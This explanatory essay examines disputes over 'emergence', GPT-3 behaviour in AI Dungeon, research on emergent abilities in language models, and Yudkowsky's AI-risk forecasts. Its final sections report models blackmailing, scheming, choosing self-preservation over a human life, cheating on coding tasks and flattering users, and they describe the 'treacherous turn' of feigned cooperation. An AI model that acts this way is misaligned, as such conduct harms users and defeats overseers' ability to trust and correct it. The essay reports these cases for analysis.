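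The deletion test is less damaging than it looks, because of the sentences Yudkowsky chose. The intelligence sentence he tests already mentions neurons firing, and the ant sentence already mentions interactions, so "emergent" adds nothing to either. Deleting it from the sentence he had complained about, "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon!", leaves "Intelligence is a phenomenon", which is much less informative. The 2017 defender compared "emergent" to "recursive". Quicksort, a method of sorting lists, is recursive, which means that it splits a list and then applies itself to the pieces. Someone who learns this can't yet write the program but knows what kind of program to look for, and replacing "recursive" with "magical" would lose that information.

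The choice of sentence matters again when cardboarddreams, in *"Emergence" isn't an explanation, it's a prayer*, applies the test to published work. In one of the sentences, the cognitive scientist James McClelland describes an "emergent tendency" to perceive items that follow the patterns of English spelling, "without explicitly representing this knowledge in a system of rules". Removing "emergent" does no harm there, but only because McClelland goes on to say what the word excludes, which is any need for someone to have put spelling rules in. He is equally specific in *New book sheds light on intelligence in humans and machines*, a Stanford University interview about *The Emergent Mind*. He explains that the title is meant to convey that the mind is not a unitary thing but arises from simple parts, none of them intelligent, and the book describes neural network models that illustrate how.

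cardboarddreams also argues that nobody could have predicted an emergent property from the parts, or it wouldn't count as emergent. But then the adjective does add something, namely that prediction from the parts fails.

### What emergence is not

Many commenters in 2007 said they had never taken "emergence" for an explanation. To them it was a description, or a label for a subject worth investigating. Yudkowsky had not quoted anyone who used it as an explanation. A later commenter wrote that almost nobody outside philosophy does, and that Yudkowsky was arguing against an imaginary opponent.

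Others argued that calling something emergent does rule something out, usually central control or a designer. People once thought the queen ran the bee colony, but its activity comes from many bees acting separately. Market prices are emergent in this sense, unlike prices set by a planning ministry. One commenter imagined a traffic jam with an ordinary explanation, a ten-car pile-up a mile ahead that has closed five of the six lanes. If the jam is instead emergent, it comes only from many drivers braking in response to each other. A driver who believes this should expect to find no wreck at the front, and may be wrong.

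On this reading, "intelligence is emergent" can be informative, depending on who hears it. Yudkowsky learns nothing from it, since he already thinks that brains are made of unintelligent neurons. In *Seq Rerun The Futility of Emergence*, a later discussion of the post, one reader had made the same complaint about someone's description of brain processes, calling the description "correct, but unhelpful". But some people doubt that unintelligent parts can produce intelligence. Another commenter imagined a philosopher who argues that simple logic gates don't understand Chinese, so no machine built from them can. "Emergent" is a fair answer to that argument, because it denies that a whole can only do what its parts do. The programmer in the commenter's story then offers to explain the code, which would explain how the machine works.

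Yudkowsky was not impressed when his readers listed examples of things that are emergent, and wrote, "Tell me what it isn't!" He had already argued in several posts that the strength of an idea lies in what it forbids.

One respondent said that liquid water is emergent but a hydrogen atom is not, because it has too few parts. Another suggested that a large triangle made of small triangles is not emergent, and got the reply that an enthusiast would call it emergent too. A third contrasted two behaviors in the online game *Asheron's Call*. Characters killing monsters to gain levels was not emergent, because the designers intended it. But the monsters ran on the same code, and the emergent behavior was that players began sacrificing their characters to bunnies so that the bunnies would gain levels.

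The game and the traffic jam meet the challenge because one can say what would have been different, such as a line in the game's design or a wreck on the road. The hydrogen atom meets it only formally. Yudkowsky later remarked that one can define the set of left-handed, red-haired Canadian women, but can probably infer nothing interesting about its members beyond the definition. Classifying things by their number of parts seems similarly uninformative, unless having many parts reliably comes with some other property.

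He had a better point when he asked why so many people found the concept useful yet defined it differently. He had used a market crash as an example. To one commenter, calling the crash emergent meant that it had more order than gas molecules moving at random, while to another it meant that investors' ordinary behaviour produces booms and crashes without a special rule about interest rates and debt. Someone told only that the crash was emergent can't tell which of these to believe. Commenters replied that people disagree just as much about "intelligence" and "bias". When someone raised the point about intelligence with him in 2009, he said that he tried to say "optimization" instead as often as he could get away with.

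### The superconductor

In the most quoted exchange under the post, a reader asked whether superconductivity and ferromagnetism weren't perfect examples of emergent phenomena. (A superconductor carries current without resistance, and a ferromagnet is an ordinary permanent magnet.) "Yes," Yudkowsky replied. "So are non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism. That's the problem." Another reader answered that non-superconductivity is not emergent, because a lump of material that doesn't superconduct consists of smaller lumps that don't either, so nothing new has appeared.

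The two of them may have meant different things. "Non-superconductivity" can mean the mere absence of superconductivity, in which case the objection to Yudkowsky's remark is right. It can also mean ordinary conductivity, with resistance. A single particle has neither this nor superconductivity, so in that sense both are emergent and Yudkowsky was right. A critic reviewing the exchange in 2025 rejected this second reading because it would make the remark a non sequitur. The fact that two different things are both emergent is no objection to the word.

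This doesn't count against using "emergence" as a description. But suppose someone asks why a cold piece of lead has lost its electrical resistance and is told that this is an emergent phenomenon. The same answer could have been given if the lead had kept its resistance, so it is a fake explanation in Yudkowsky's sense. Physicists have a better explanation, which is that the electrons form pairs at low temperature, and they can use it to predict when the resistance should return. So the second reading seems more likely, and the remark is sound as long as it's aimed at people who offer emergence as a cause.

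### Weak and strong

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "emergence" for two different claims. Weak emergence means that a whole has properties that its parts lack, as a watch can tell the time though none of its cogs can. Hardly anyone disputes this. Strong emergence means that nobody could derive some of those properties from the parts and their interactions, even in principle. Some of Yudkowsky's readers called that nonsense. Another answered that strong emergence could be true because reductionism isn't necessarily true. A reader quoted in the later discussion found strong emergence in the introduction to a textbook, *Foundations of Neuroeconomics*, as a reason why some psychological phenomena might never reduce to lower-level science.

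Eric Raymond, a programmer known for his writing on open-source software, disagreed with the post in 2009. He held that calling intelligence emergent signals that nobody could ever explain it in terms of neurons, or groups of neurons, alone. Yudkowsky answered that many people had told him the word had a useful meaning, "And it's a different meaning every time." He compared this to letting two theologians debate using the word "God" instead of saying what each of them means by it. He did not discuss Raymond's definition further, but guessed that his readers would find it almost right. One reader promptly replied that it was exactly right, and that the other proposed definitions meant the same thing.

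The 2017 defender also claimed to agree with Raymond, yet defined an emergent property as one that the parts do not possess. The two definitions conflict when applied to Yudkowsky's preferred sentence about ants. If models of individual ants predict what the colony does, the colony's behaviour is emergent by the 2017 definition, because no single ant behaves like a colony, but not by Raymond's, because it can be explained in terms of ants alone. Two people who thought they were defending the same idea disagreed about the standard example, which is good evidence for Yudkowsky's complaint and better than any he gave himself.

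Strong emergence does rule something out, though. It rules out deriving the property from the parts, much as vitalism ruled out a chemical account of life. It also shares vitalism's weakness, because it doesn't predict what the underivable property will do. People probably misuse emergence most often by assuming that a property the parts lack can't be derived from them, as when they point out that no neuron is conscious and conclude that neuroscience can't explain consciousness.

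### When the rules are known

Some commenters used "emergent" for a narrower kind of ignorance, in which one knows the rules but can find out their results only by working through them. Their example was Langton's ant, a program that moves a point around an infinite grid of black and white squares. The "ant" turns right on white and left on black, and flips the colour of each square as it leaves. For a few hundred steps it makes simple, often symmetrical patterns. Then it moves with no apparent order until, after around 10,000 steps, it starts repeating a cycle of 104 steps that carries it diagonally across the grid for ever, leaving a pattern called a highway. The ant has built a highway in every trial so far, but the commenter who described it could not say why the rules produce one.

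This commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that "emergent" explains nothing about the highway. Calling the highway emergent means that one knows the rules but doesn't know a shorter route from them to the result. Yudkowsky had asked his readers whether emergence was a property of things or a perspective on them, and if a perspective, whether it expressed knowledge or ignorance. By this commenter's definition it expresses some of each, and someone who finds a shortcut should stop using the word. The definition also excludes cases that others include. In the board game Go, the opponent cannot capture a group of stones that encloses two separate spaces. The commenter who raised this example called it emergent because it isn't stated in the rules, but anyone can prove it in a minute, so it doesn't meet this definition.

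The physicist Philip Anderson made the serious scientific version of this point in his 1972 essay "More Is Different". He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knows those laws can reconstruct the world from them. At each new scale, he argued, scientists need new concepts and as much inspiration as at the scale below. He also gave broken symmetry as a mechanism for some of the novelty. For example, the laws that govern the atoms in a crystal are the same at every position, but the crystal itself occupies a particular one. Yudkowsky had allowed from the start for appeals to emergence that are followed by a model, as Anderson's is.

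### The argument in 2025

In 2025 a blogger tried to defend the word "emergence" by defining it as a cycle in which some friction disturbs a stable system, the system reaches a new balance, and that balance becomes the basis for something else. The blogger accused Yudkowsky of attacking a straw man when he equated emergence with magic. One reader searched the web for "the power of emergence" to see whether anyone held that view. The first page of results included an interview with Steven Johnson, who had written a popular book on emergence and called it "something magical that happens in certain systems".

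The blogger replied that Johnson was speaking figuratively, which seems right, since Johnson immediately went on to describe ants that follow simple rules without any global information about where the food is. Another critic thought the search was unfair because most of what people write on any subject is bad. This critic said that Yudkowsky had quoted Kelvin when he attacked vitalism, but had quoted nobody when he attacked emergence and had taken on its weakest defenders. The searcher answered that he had tried only one phrase and that one of his finds was a respectable academic text. He added that a new definition, however good, doesn't answer criticism of how people were using the old one.

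The new definition also has problems. It excludes some things, such as the heat and noise from traffic. But a disturbed system in this scheme "either dies or finds a new equilibrium", which covers most of what can happen to it, and the blogger finds the cycle in slime moulds, immune systems, the internet and Hegel's philosophy of history. Nobody could use the cycle to predict whether a particular disturbed system would survive.

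Yudkowsky's complaint about the noun "emergence" has held up well. None of his critics gave a case in which someone used the word, with no model behind it, to predict what a market or a mind would do. His claim that people commonly use it this way still rests on his own memory of conversations and a few examples that others have found. He was wrong to suggest that the adjective "emergent" never adds anything. A driver who hears a traffic jam called emergent can conclude that there is no wreck to look for, provided the driver knows which of the word's half a dozen meanings the speaker has in mind.

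## Vague explanations of what AI systems can do

### A puzzle in AI Dungeon

The metal plate story is probably invented, but something very similar happened in the summer of 2020 to people trying out GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model. Many of them used it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose paid "Dragon" setting ran on GPT-3. Rafael Harth (2020), in *The "AI Dungeons" Dragon Model is heavily path dependent*, used the game to test how sensibly GPT-3 would talk about ethics.

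Harth set up an interview with an imaginary philanthropist called Amalia Torres. He asked her whether to murder someone for no reason and whether to save a drowning child, and the game wrote her answers. Then he offered her a choice between button A, which would kill ten random people, and button B, which would save ten children from malaria. Of the ten replies he generated, seven chose B and three avoided the question. He then started again and pasted in the whole conversation, including Amalia's earlier answers, as a single prompt. This time one reply in ten chose B, after first naming A ("Button A...I mean button B"). Two others recommended pressing both.

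In that first run, Harth had regenerated the early answers until he got good ones, so he repeated the test and kept whatever answers came first. The dialogue produced five votes for B, three for A and two non-answers. The pasted version produced mostly sighs and evasions, and a suggestion that "we should just kill all the children".

Harth had assumed that the AI "just predicts each new word based on all previous words", in which case it shouldn't matter who wrote them. The words were the same both times, so his theory ruled out what he saw. He was like the student who applies the heat equation and finds the plate warm on the wrong side. He reported the difference without making up a reason for it.

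One of his readers, Viliam, had shared Harth's assumption and wrote only, "Now I am confused." Others suggested reasons. Andy Jones was fairly confident that Latitude, the company behind the game, wrapped players' input in something else before sending it to GPT-3, so that one long prompt and several short ones would reach the model in different forms. Another reader thought that GPT-3 had picked up sarcasm from the internet and that some of its apparent stupidity was an attempt at humour.

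On 2 August the game's developer, Nick Walton, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), disclosed that GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, wrote the first reply to any custom prompt. The company did this to stop people from using the game as a back door to GPT-3. In Harth's dialogues, GPT-2 had therefore written only the answer about murder, and GPT-3 had written the answer about the buttons. When he pasted everything in at once, the answer about the buttons was the first reply, so it came from GPT-2.

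One commenter called the affair "an excellent exercise in noticing confusion" and handed out marks, none of them full. The commenter gave Harth and Viliam partial marks for not proposing an explanation, and gave Jones zero and told Jones to "take a Bayes penalty".

The zero seems harsh for Jones's guess. He gave no reason why the dialogue should do better than the single prompt and not worse, so to that extent his guess would have fitted the opposite result. But he also warned that the cause might lie in the game and not in GPT-3. That does rule something out, because if it was right, anyone who sent the same text straight to GPT-3 should have found that its history made no difference. Walton called the game a poor test of GPT-3 for similar reasons, saying that the company had also trained the model further on text adventures, cut its replies off at certain points and sent it only the last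 thousand or so tokens (words or pieces of words). A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained that outsiders didn't know what the game did to the model. Jones was right to suspect the game, but he named the wrong mechanism and was too sure of it, so his guess deserves perhaps half marks. The appeal to sarcasm deserved the zero more, because it could account for silly answers in either condition but not for the difference between them.

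Someone came closest by guessing that custom games ran on GPT-2 throughout. A participant in the thread remembered rejecting this idea because some of the replies were too good for GPT-2. The objection was sound and failed only because the game changed models after the first reply. Walton's explanation also suggests an experiment that nobody in the thread reported trying. If a player typed any opening line, let the game respond, and only then pasted in the interview, the good answers should return.

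### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues named a pattern that several groups had noticed as language models grew. They defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In a standard example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Wei listed 137 such abilities.

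The definition labels the pattern without explaining it. If someone asks why the largest model can add, "addition is an emergent ability" is a fake explanation in Yudkowsky's sense, because if the model still couldn't add, people could have said that the ability had not emerged yet. Wei and colleagues did not offer it as an explanation, and called for research into why such abilities appear. But their definition does include a claim that could be false, which is that nobody could have predicted the ability. Even if small models lack an ability, some other measurement of those models might have revealed that it would appear in larger ones.

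Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that this was often the case. They suppose that a model's error on each token falls smoothly as the model grows. If N is the number of parameters, the chance of getting one token right might be p = exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is a positive constant and α a negative one, so that p creeps up towards 1. Researchers who test addition usually give a mark only when every digit is right. For an answer of L tokens, the chance of that is roughly p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is roughly L(1 − p). With five digits, one per token, the two measures look very different:

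| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance that all five are right | Expected number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

The last column falls steadily with the first, but the middle column stays low for a long time and then rises sharply. The calculation treats the digits as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not quite true. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions and seem to have no ability. Multiple-choice marking has a similar effect. On a question with two options, a model whose confidence in the right one rises from 49% to 51% goes from no marks to full marks.

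This explanation makes three predictions that could have failed. The jumps should vanish when researchers give the same outputs partial credit, small models should score slightly above chance on a large enough test, and longer answers should reduce accuracy geometrically but increase the number of wrong tokens only about linearly. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models in the GPT-3 family on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers, and found that all three predictions held.

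Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. If abilities appear suddenly, the jumps should show up under any reasonable way of scoring. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any. In a set of cases that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, multiple-choice marking and an exact match with the right answer. Google's LaMDA models had jumped on some multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probability for each option was from the truth. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. For example, they took a network that was getting steadily better at reconstructing pictures and counted only the pictures whose error fell below a cutoff.

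They were careful about the conclusion. They wrote that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, not that language models can't have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive partial credit

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey since revised to include work from 2026, raises several objections. One is that the partial-credit measure in the arithmetic tests counts how many tokens would have to change, so a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 is off by only one token even though its answer is wrong by 7,000. This is a fair objection to the measure as a test of arithmetic, but Schaeffer and colleagues used it to find out whether the errors on each token decline smoothly, and it seems adequate for that.

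The survey also notes that the plots with more test data use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks gentle. A user who needs correct sums would notice that rise. But this is consistent with the metric explanation, under which the rise is real but could have been predicted from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues are more open to criticism for judging the match between their curves and the data by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests. Their automatic criterion for a jump was also strict. Berti and colleagues calculate that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, far below the threshold of 100. That weakens the count of 5 metrics in 39, but not the figure of 92%, which came from the hand-labelled cases.

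Some abilities seemed to jump even when the scoring gave partial credit. One was translation from French to English, which researchers had scored with BLEU, a measure of how many runs of words a translation shares with a reference. But BLEU can give zero to a translation that shares no run of four words with the reference, and Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU, too, turns a small change in the error rate into a large change in the score.

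Newer experiments are harder to explain away. Berti and colleagues report that Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and still found jumps when they scored them on two multiple-choice exams using the Brier score and the probability given to the right option. Performance stayed near chance until the model's average error in predicting text fell below a certain level, then rose abruptly. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, the model memorised almost nothing from them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. The threshold appeared in the prediction error itself, which is a smooth measure.

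The survey also covers Sun and Wang (2025), who compared 1,186 published models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on another six, and found no sharp jump on any of the twelve. Zhao and colleagues (2026), also in the survey, may have found out why studies disagree. On simple tasks such as counting, they trained between 200 and 250 small models at each size, identical except for the random numbers used to start training. Near the critical size, most models had either learned the task or failed to, with few in between, and this split remained under continuous metrics. The chance that a model learned the task rose smoothly with size. A researcher who trains only one model at each size, which is as much as most can afford, may therefore see a sudden jump or a gentle slope depending on luck.

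So the metric explanation is probably right about many of the original cases, but not all of them. Experimenters could establish this within about three years because the explanation predicted where the jumps should disappear. Nobody could have similarly tested the claim that abilities emerge with scale.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that both sides have focused on the wrong thing, because surprise and sudden jumps aren't essential to emergence as complexity science understands it. Emergence requires a system to reorganise so that a few large-scale variables are enough to predict what it does, as engineers can predict the flow of water from its pressure and mass without following the molecules. To show emergence in a language model, researchers must find such variables inside the network and demonstrate that they account for its behaviour.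 A jump in test scores isn't enough, since even an ordinary computer program that is missing its final loop will start working all at once when someone adds it.

Their best-known example is a network that received only lists of legal moves in Othello and seemed to form an internal picture of the board. If it had, altering that picture should change the moves it predicts. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak, and cite a rival study that found a large collection of rules of thumb instead of a compact model. Experiments can settle the dispute, so this use of "emergent" meets Yudkowsky's 2007 demand that his readers tell him what emergence isn't. Berti and colleagues point out that most of Wei's 137 abilities remain unexamined by this standard.

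### "It only predicts the next word"

People who doubt that language models are intelligent also have a stock phrase, that the model only predicts the next word. The argument below applies Yudkowsky's test to that phrase, but it is not his own argument.

The phrase can have content, since it led Harth to expect the same answers from his two procedures, and he learned something when they differed. But people usually offer it as a reason why models can't do something or don't really do it, and then it is much less clear which outcomes the phrase rules out. If a model gets a sum wrong, a doubter can say that it was only predicting the next word, and can say the same of a larger model that gets the sum right.

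"Predicting words" describes the model's output, and it places no obvious limit on how much the model must work out to produce it. The next word after "the murderer was" at the end of a detective story may depend on every clue in the book. Krakauer and colleagues, who are sceptical about machine intelligence, note that neural networks can in principle approximate any function, and that arithmetic is a function.

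Some doubters did name things that word prediction ruled out, such as original mathematics. That was a real forecast, and it was wrong, because by 2026 language models were proving conjectures that had been open for decades. A doubter who responds that the models are still only predicting words is no longer forecasting what they can't do. The description is also less accurate than it was, since developers now train reasoning models further by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results and not only for matching human text.

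Krakauer and colleagues make a more careful version of the sceptical case. They accept that many of the models' capabilities will probably exceed ours, as those of calculators have for a long time, but they reserve "intelligence" for doing more with less, by finding a few compact ideas and reusing them. No list of solved problems could refute this view, because it isn't about how many problems a model solves. But it does have consequences that an experimenter could look for. Krakauer and colleagues observe that a person told a rule in a sentence can reorganise what they know within minutes, and they say nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of change in a language model.

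### Yudkowsky's own forecasts

Yudkowsky is now best known for predicting that superhuman AI will kill everyone, and critics have applied his own test to that prediction. In their essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They wrote the essay for the website of Mechanize, a company whose critics, they say, expect its work to destroy the world.

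Yudkowsky and Soares hold that AIs "steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness". Mechanize quotes their six kinds of evidence for this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed in tests. In an invented scenario, several companies' models chose to let a person die in order to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update, and chatbots drove some users to delusion and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases look just like what their theory predicts.

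The six cases support Yudkowsky and Soares's theory only if well-behaved models would have counted against it, at least a little. People who share their view often say that good behaviour is no comfort, because a weak AI with bad aims has every reason to cooperate until it is strong enough to win. Nick Bostrom called the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". But Yudkowsky and Soares can't count both good and bad behaviour as evidence for their theory, any more than the accusers of witches could count both as evidence of witchcraft.

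A rival theory might also have predicted these behaviors. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, so a model that has learned from human writing and human approval might do the same without any alien drives. The six cases are evidence against the view that training would reliably make models helpful, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the models have alien drives or badly supervised human ones.

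"Unfalsifiable" is too strong, however, because the theory rules out one outcome, in which somebody builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods and people go on living. But that test comes last, and if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be alive to record the result. He has long held that the end of the process is easier to foresee than the route, much as one can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing a single move in advance. That position is coherent, but we trust the grandmaster to win because of thousands of earlier games, and there have been no earlier superintelligences. One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that it is a mistake to accept only empirical evidence. Arguments do count, but anyone who relies on them alone can't also cite new developments in AI as confirmation.

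In late 2021 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to progress more smoothly than Yudkowsky did, pressed him to say in advance where their predictions differed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

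Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so he scored one bit higher on the logarithmic score. Someone who had thought the two men's views equally likely should have moved to odds of 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, that person should have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 92/84, or about 0.13 bits, because both men had thought that result more likely. It would take about ten independent results as good as this one to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. Even then, they would support Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI improves, not his view of what it will do to us.
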